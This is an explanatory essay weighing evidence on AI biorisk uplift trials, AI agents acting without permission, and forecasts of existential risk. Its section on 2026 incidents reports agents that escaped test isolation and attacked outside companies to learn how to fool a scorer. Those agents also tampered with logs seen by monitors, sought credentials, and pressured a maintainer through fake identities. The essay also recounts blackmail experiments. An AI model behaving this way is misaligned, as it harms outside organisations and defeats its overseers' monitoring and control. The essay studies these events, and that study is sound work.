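The participants were beginners working alone for about 156 hours, so the trial does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist, a team, or someone prepared to keep trying for a year. Participants also did not have to carry out a complete project, which would have included finding materials, equipping a laboratory and avoiding the police. Leaving out these steps could make the results too reassuring or too alarming.

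These gaps limit how far a null result should lower estimates of the danger. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the danger, if real, comes from AI teaching beginners quickly, and that a trial would have 80% power to detect that effect. If the danger comes about in some other way, the trial would find an effect only by chance. A null result would then lower a 50% prior that the danger is real to about 34%, compared with 17% if the whole danger lay with beginners.

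Another problem is the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model can do and what testers get it to do. Models can read photographs, which might help with troubleshooting, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Some participants hardly used the models. People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and those with AI found the models less helpful in week eight than in week two.

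Heavier users of AI did not do significantly better at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between amount of use and success. But they estimated that heavier use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. This is another case where there was too little data to tell a useful effect from none.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of work done entirely on computers, shows the elicitation gap more directly. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models often scored higher alone than the beginners did with their help, so some beginners were asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. This result and the laboratory trial's can both be right, because knowing the answer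 to a biology question is only part of laboratory work.

The gap's importance depends on the attacker. An impatient person working alone might get no more from a model than the students did, but a determined group could spend months learning to use it well. METR points out that outsiders may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

Participants used the models poorly, but the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026, reports a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND. In one core task, the reanalysis examined a planning step that people could complete on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 finished the task, which suggested that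 most had failed for lack of manual skill. But many had requested several options, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work. The success rate at the manual stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

The 29 may also have been better than the others at laboratory work, so correct advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. But if bad advice was a large part of the obstacle, better models could remove that part. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They treated laboratory trials with newer models as still to come, so in late 2026 the best evidence about beginners was still based on models more than a year old.

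### Forecasters surprised in both directions

Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test, then overestimated what passing it would mean for beginners in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

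Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who had assumed this capability was far off because AI did not yet have it would have been wrong by at least five years.

The same institute then asked people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

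| Group | Predicted completion, internet only | Predicted completion with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but this is a guess, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one result and small groups.

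Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the outcome and reconsidered the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change makes sense if most of the risk comes from laboratory accidents or skilled people, whom the trial did not study. But a forecaster who had expected a large effect, and had feared AI mainly because of it, should have changed her estimate more.

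The trial also gives a reason to doubt the increase to 1.5% in the earlier survey. AI had passed the test that the specialists treated as a warning sign, but it then gave beginners much less practical help than most forecasters expected. The later forecasters answered after o3 had passed the test, and their starting median for a similar event was still 0.3%. They were different people, so this does not show that anyone changed their mind, but a warning sign is of little use if risk estimates stay the same after it appears.

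### Acting before the evidence is clear

Two AI companies took precautions before the trial ended. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them. In July OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

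The trial included Claude Opus 4 with its filters off, so the result bears on Anthropic's decision. It suggests that the danger from beginners was smaller than many experts had feared. That does not make the decision unreasonable, since a precaution has to rest on what people know at the time, and in mid-2025 most forecasters expected AI to help beginners much more than it did. The trial also provides little evidence about users with more training.

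In 2026 Anthropic ran a trial with 33 participants for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Biologists with doctoral-level training wrote plans for dangerous biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable. The exercise was written, so it did not test what the biologists could do in a laboratory. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory procedures, below the experts' 54%, although OpenAI's models beat experts on other biology tests.

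Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, argues in the METR essay that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgent. Filters take months to build, and using them early lets developers find out when the filters block legitimate science. A laboratory trial also takes far longer than the days or weeks companies usually leave between training a model and releasing it. Companies launched four new frontier models during this one. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are reliable.

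He admits this works only if a company can correct its mistake. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the filters after a bad result, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The same inconclusive evidence can therefore justify releasing a model that the company runs itself and withholding one that people would download.

Governments can also respond by funding research. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its work includes looking for new medicines as well as preventing misuse, so part of the spending could be useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

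The Forecasting Research Institute's specialists thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk of a major epidemic. Their median estimate of that risk rose to 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These are opinions about an imagined future, but they are a reason to compare the cost of safeguards with the risk they might remove.

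### When "cannot rule out" is a fair standard

Critics object that nobody can satisfy a demand to rule out a danger. If beginners fail with AI, those making the demand can still say that experts might succeed, that the testers asked the wrong questions, or that the next model will be better. Meanwhile, filters may keep honest scientists from getting help. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that anyone who claims AI increases biological risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. It finds existing studies immature, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency.

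The critics are right that "we cannot rule it out" describes the state of the evidence and gives no probability of harm. A company that had run no tests could say it about any product. But developers had been able to rule out such risks for earlier models. METR explains that, until recently, biology tests on which AI did worse than experts helped them do so. Developers lost that reassurance when models began to beat experts on written tests, though those results did not in themselves show that the danger was real.

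To keep the standard fair, a company can say in advance which results would make it more or less worried. To test whether a new model doubles the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, it would need around 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. It could promise to keep its strongest safeguards if it found a doubling, and to relax those aimed at beginners if the interval around the estimated effect excluded a doubling. The promise would need an end date, because the result would apply only to the models tested. The company would also need to run separate trials for skilled users.

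Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median forecast of 0.3% for a major outbreak. This would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with 2026 models found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may prove too low if the models' better advice helps beginners as much as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest it could.

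## AI agents acting without permission

Another fear is that AI agents will do harmful things nobody asked for. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task over many steps, running software or using websites with little supervision. In late 2025 a sceptic could write that nobody had seen the dangerous form of this behaviour. A year later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute had all reported agents that acted against real computer systems without permission.

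### The sceptical case in 2025

The argument that AI may destroy humanity usually builds on an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he suggested that a machine more intelligent than its designers could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. The process would end in a superintelligence, and if its goals conflicted with ours, we might be unable to stop it. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) answers that none of these steps has appeared in sixty years. He rejects the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and argues that so long an absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

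His case is stronger than most because he also argues about the mechanism. People still choose the objective, the data and the range of possible changes when a model learns, so he thinks a model cannot redesign itself. In experiments that tried to start a cycle of self-improvement, performance rose modestly for one or two rounds and then levelled off. He also thinks current models' faults look ordinary. They invent facts because they complete patterns too confidently, and they flatter their users, which is nearly the opposite of plotting against them.

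### How many of the sixty years count

El Louadi is right that the absence of harm so far should lower our estimate of the danger, but how much depends on how long AI systems have been capable of causing that harm. No program in 1975 could have broken into a company or rewritten itself, so the fact that none did is not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Suppose a real danger has a 5% chance of appearing in each year when systems are capable of it. If all sixty years counted, its absence would lower a 50% prior to 4%. If only the last two counted, the prior would fall to 47%.

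METR's measurements suggest that the smaller number is closer to the truth. In 2025 it timed skilled people on software tasks and used those times to estimate the length of task each model could complete half the time. That length was a few seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about an hour for the best models of early 2025. An agent that fails at tasks longer than a few minutes cannot carry out an intrusion that takes days, so nearly all of the sixty years were no test of this danger.

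The long wait counts against people who expected trouble sooner. Good, for example, thought it more likely than not that someone would build his machine in the twentieth century. But the delay is little evidence about how agents will behave once they exist. El Louadi also concedes that the record up to 2025 does not rule out later acceleration.

Scott Alexander argued that the danger begins only above some threshold of ability, much as a patient may survive small doses of a drug but not larger ones. One reply is that scaling laws, which relate a model's errors in predicting text to the computing power used to train it, have held smoothly over a millionfold range. Yet smooth progress can have abrupt effects on long tasks. If an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right, it will almost never finish at 90% accuracy per step. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%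 of the time. So agents may well have a threshold, even though propaganda seems not to.

### Demonstrations in the laboratory

By the time El Louadi wrote, researchers had already deliberately produced misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. In June 2025 Anthropic described experiments in which models from several developers handled email for an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. Instructing them not to do such things made the threats less common but did not stop them. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

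One case like this refutes the claim that a model cannot behave this way, but it provides very little information about how often a model will. The frequency in real use is the share of tasks in which a similar situation arises, multiplied by the chance that the model then misbehaves. If that chance is one half and the situation arises in one task in 1,000, the model will misbehave once in 2,000 tasks. If the situation arises in one task in 10 million, the model will misbehave once in 20 million. The experiment does not measure how often the situation arises in real use, because the researchers created it every time.

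Critics who called the scenario contrived were therefore right to distrust it as a forecast. It was still good evidence about the mechanism, although a model might have treated the scenario as fiction and continued the story. To learn whether the behaviour would occur when nobody had arranged it, people had to wait until agents had enough freedom and then observe what they did.

### The incidents of 2026

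In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard cybersecurity problems. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents got around these restrictions and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though no person had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

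OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

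The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise in the same month. It had deliberately given agents internet access, with the developers' filters switched off, and set them a security challenge 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing several identities and using them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that such goal-directed deception had until recently been "largely theoretical".

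Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta and Google also traced unauthorised access to badly configured tests, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations its models might have affected. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covers disclosures from September. In November OpenAI revealed a near miss in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but was not sure.

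After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler judged that they showed the risk was no longer hypothetical but did not establish an industry pattern. By October there was more of a pattern, though the cases were not fully independent. Meta's and Anthropic's cases both involved the same outside testing firm, Irregular, so its mistakes may account for several of them.

All of these agents were being tested, but nobody designed the tests to elicit this behaviour, and the agents reached real systems. This refutes the claim that such things happen only in staged demonstrations. It is less clear whether they happen in everyday use, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes milder cases from early 2026. An agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without its user's approval, another employee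 followed it, and for almost two hours engineers could see data they weren't authorised to see. Meta's director of AI safety also admitted that an agent had nearly wiped her inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. Both agents exceeded their permission, but neither kept up a plan or deceived anyone.

Criminals directing agents at a target are a separate risk from agents acting without their users' permission, though news reports often mix the two. In September 2026 Spain's data protection authority announced the first data breach reported to it that involved an autonomous agent. According to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), the authority warned that one notification could not establish a statistical trend, but considered it a significant sign that AI-supported attacks were no longer theoretical. If a person directed that agent,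 the case is evidence of misuse and does not show that an agent will act against its user's wishes.

### From cases to rates

AISI's figures come closest to a rate because AISI also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Its totals for the seven models it tested imply the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
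| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

By the rule of three, the 44 clean runs are compatible with an average rate of up to about 7%, so they do not show that the other five models were safe.

Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's rate was nearly 2,000 times higher, at 10 in 122, although Mythos 5 appears in both. Most of the gap is probably due to differences in internet access. Every agent in AISI's challenge had access, whereas Anthropic searched all the runs in which Claude could have obtained it and does not report how many times it did. If only 600 runs had a working connection, the rate among them would be 1 in 100. Without knowing how many runs had internet access, readers cannot treat Anthropic's figures as proof of either danger or safety.

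The runs also influenced one another. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In OpenAI's tests, METR examined 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. The 700 attackers are therefore closer to one event than to 700 separate trials. This makes their number a poor guide to how likely another attack is to start, though it suggests that an attack may grow quickly once it has started.

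Impossible tasks seem to have raised the risk a great deal. The 898 ExploitGym problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 22% made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. AISI found that mistakes in some of its instructions had made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means, but it also saw agents overstep when they had everything they needed. People outside laboratories also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it, so this cause is not limited to tests.

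### Incidents that nobody had noticed

For part of 2026, the public record was missing incidents that had already happened. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages by May. Someone who said in June that no AI agent had ever broken into a real company without instructions would have been mistaken, but could not have known it because no such break-in had been publicly reported.

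The two victim organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes an October advisory from India's computer emergency team about agents that had read the business records of Indian organisations during research and testing. None of the organisations had detected the access. They learned of it because the agents' developers reviewed their own records and told them.

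Disclosure is also slow. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the company Manifold Security listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. The true delay is probably longer, because the list is missing the slowest cases, which have not been disclosed yet. A lack of news about incidents in a given month is therefore almost no evidence that few happened that month.

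Companies also do not necessarily publish everything they know. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court had tested the allegation, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted as a loss of control.

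### What the agents were trying to do

METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and found that the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to learn how an automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a general way to produce the answers to their problems. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject answers not obtained in the intended way. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

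This is cheating on a very large scale, not a bid for power. Developers already knew a simpler form of it as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that nobody intended. However, some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in order to gather information for the group. OpenAI reports that others lost sight of their own tasks and sought credentials and access that might be useful to the group later. People who fear an AI takeover have long predicted that seeking access for possible later use would be one of the steps towards it.

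The agents also tampered with about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, so that the record showed a different action from the one they had taken. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. But METR relied on these same transcripts, so it could not rule out that it had missed more skilful tampering. Its account of the agents' motives is still fairly good evidence, because they seem not to have tried to disguise their reasoning. A similar account would be weaker evidence about agents that did try.

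METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. By 19 July, agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which METR did not investigate. METR also did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the takeover of OpenAI's machines a significant loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks but began stopping the runs once it noticed what was happening, so the incident meets only part of the definition.

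Anthropic saw no sign that any of its models had a goal of its own, and considers its incidents closer to a failure of operations than a failure of alignment. That is reasonable for a model wrongly told it is in a simulation, but it does not fully explain why Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising, in all four of its runs, that the target was real. The newest of the three models stopped by itself when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but that it would need more testing to be confident. AISI's results are a further reason for doubt, since Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, took 17 of the 19 actions.

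Anyone who thought that agents would never deceive people or attack outsiders without instructions should give up that view after these incidents. The incidents are weaker evidence that AI will try to seize power. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance of that, and that incidents like these had a 60% chance of occurring in 2026 if AI will try to seize power and a 30% chance if it won't, since reward hacking alone could produce them. She should raise her estimate from 20% to 33%. A sceptic who thought the incidents equally likely either way should not change his estimate, but he has to explain why agents would be no more likely to seek access without permission if AI will one day seek power.

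### Whether AI is improving itself

The incidents do not refute El Louadi's claim about self-improvement, because breaking into a server is different from designing a better model. But his two charts support the claim less than they appear to. One shows steady progress from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He explains that he derived this line from the growth in computing power, using a scaling law to convert that growth into expected progress. The line would probably look just as smooth if models had begun to redesign themselves, so its smoothness is not evidence that they had not.

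The other chart shows that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. Diminishing returns may explain some of the decline, but scores on the test can't exceed 100, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

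His claim that human researchers conceived the main advances of 2023 to 2025 is better supported. By 2026 AI companies were using their models for much of their own programming, so his description of people in control at every stage had become less accurate. A self-sustaining loop would also require research to speed up by a larger factor than the work grows with each generation of models. If each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next improvement takes twice as much work, each step takes a third longer than the last, and progress slows unless people add more staff or computing power. If each generation made research 2.5 times as fast, with the same doubling of work, each step would take 20% less time, and progress would speed up by itself.

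Nobody had publicly shown by late 2026 that AI research was in the second situation. This lack of evidence is more informative than it was in the previous sixty years, because models were now doing some of the research. But the record is still short, and a loop might be hard to recognise at first because spending on computing power was also rising, which would speed up progress too.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

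Governments that act on early signs of a danger may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late to prevent the harm. The International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepares for governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

AISI had judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. Both decisions were sensible given the lack of earlier incidents, but that evidence came from weaker models. AISI says that in several cases only the alertness of individual people prevented a worse result.

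El Louadi thinks the opposite mistake is more common. He argues that talk of superintelligence draws money and attention away from harms that are already observable, such as lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. In his view, it lets those companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and encourages the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He also doubts that anyone can design rules for a kind of machine that does not exist.

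After the 2026 incidents, El Louadi's last objection no longer holds for agents. AISI now plans to restrict internet access more finely, watch tests while they run and check that tasks have a permitted solution. OpenAI, which calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", is isolating its agents more strongly and monitoring their reasoning more closely. These measures make sense without a belief in superintelligence, and most would have been worth taking even if the chance of an attack had been quite low. A long moratorium on AI development would mean giving up far more, and incidents that better-run tests might have prevented are not enough to justify one. Its supporters have to argue from dangers that have not yet appeared, and for those El Louadi's objection still largely holds.

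He also worries about the companies' influence. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that concern that companies might stop inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other evaluators deep access to its models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

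Such access could also provide the missing rates. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a company's training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred. Such a count would include the times agents could have overstepped but did not, which lists of incidents leave out.

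## How forecasters treat events that have never occurred

People who forecast human extinction have no past cases to count because it has never happened, whereas investigators can count how often an AI agent has run and how often it misbehaved. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for these risks because forecasters have to wait too long to learn whether they were right, and it is hard to find events that would indicate the outcome in advance. Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute began its tournament on catastrophic risks, which tried to address both problems.

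### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked on 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. They debated their forecasts in teams and then revised them. The institute offered money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize, so on questions about dates after 2030 the institute rewarded them for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

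The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts. In the rows on AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in the relevant field.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
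| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes's theorem requires, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and worried less about embarrassment when the forecast date was far away. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others would be.

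That pattern fits the explanation, but it could also come from consistent reasoning. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses human ability should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Participants offered more mundane reasons in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and another had wanted to talk by video call. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual from the start, in that about 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated preventing extinction as a priority.

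The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. In the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though there were only five AI experts in that fifth. This is weak support for the low estimates, because superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, and their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Predicting opinions is also a different skill from predicting events.

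The very small numbers may be unreliable. In the public survey that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. One of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities, but the tournament had not tested this.

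### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. For an event that has never happened, the base rate depends almost entirely on which cases they accept as comparable.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most common base rate for nuclear catastrophe was zero, because the bombs of 1945 killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Some participants instead counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Others excluded 1945 because it fell during a world war. One team found that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Among those who started from zero, some then applied the rule of three, some named no method, and some judged how close each near miss had come, which one team admitted was "very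 subjective".

The arguments about AI followed a similar pattern. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the institute, reports that people with low estimates pointed to earlier predictions of human-level AI that had failed. They also thought it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone, since millions of people live in remote places. People with high estimates also cited past forecasts, replying that AI had recently progressed faster than experts predicted. They listed ways AI might kill on a large scale, such as engineered diseases or attacks on supply chains.

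In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while people worried about AI started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first approach gives a 1% chance of disaster and the second gives 33%. A forecaster who puts 90% of her weight on the first will arrive at about 4%, and one who divides her weight equally will arrive at 17%. Her estimate depends almost entirely on how much weight she gives the more frightening comparison. To justify that weight, she has to argue about the mechanism, for example about whether the comparison is weaker because people design AI systems.

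Base rates are a good starting point, but they are not enough to settle the argument. A forecaster can at least report the estimates from several reference classes, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of class. She can also test a reference class by using it to forecast questions that will soon have answers.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

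The groups tied overall, but the forecasts about AI were far off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results of three tests of language models and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
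| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in language models probably caused all four, so they are not independent. If we treat them as a single event and use each group's average probability, the ratio is only 2.5 to 1. The true weight of the evidence lies between these figures. Either way, the reference class of overhyped AI predictions was a poor guide to these outcomes.

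The experts' forecasts on climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were right about only one.

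Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned improbable events, which did not occur, or quantities that moved slowly. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

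"No change" is hard to beat as a forecast because, when an event is rare, saying 0% scores almost as well as giving the true probability. A common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability of 2%, a forecaster who says 0% will score 0.0200 on average, one who correctly says 2% will score 0.0196, and a worried one who says 10% will score 0.0260. Over 20 independent questions of this kind, there is a 67% chance that none of the events happens, in which case always saying 0% earns a perfect score.

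The rule scores slightly better than other forecasts on most questions and much worse on the rare question where something happens, so its success is no evidence that the risks were zero. If the rare event is a catastrophe, missing it matters more than being slightly more accurate on all the other questions.

The institute found no sign that trusting the forecasters who had been most accurate so far would settle the dispute about extinction. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, although with only 38 questions, a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed.

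*Long range subjective probability* (2016) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise had given no advantage in the short run. This suggests that knowledge can help over decades on some subjects. But these forecasters had precedents for both kinds of event, because states had acquired nuclear weapons and borders had moved before.

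### How little quiet years can settle

If one forecaster gives each of a series of dangerous events a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance, every event that fails to occur favours the first forecaster by 0.99/0.95, or 1.04 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes 73 independent events that fail to occur, which would take 73 years at one a year. A single event that did occur would favour the second forecaster by 5 to 1 and cancel the evidence from 39 that did not.

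The tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe make the difficulty plain.

| AI catastrophe by | Experts | Superforecasters | If none occurs, odds favour superforecasters by | If one occurs, odds favour experts by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 1.003 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 1.04 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 1.11 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |

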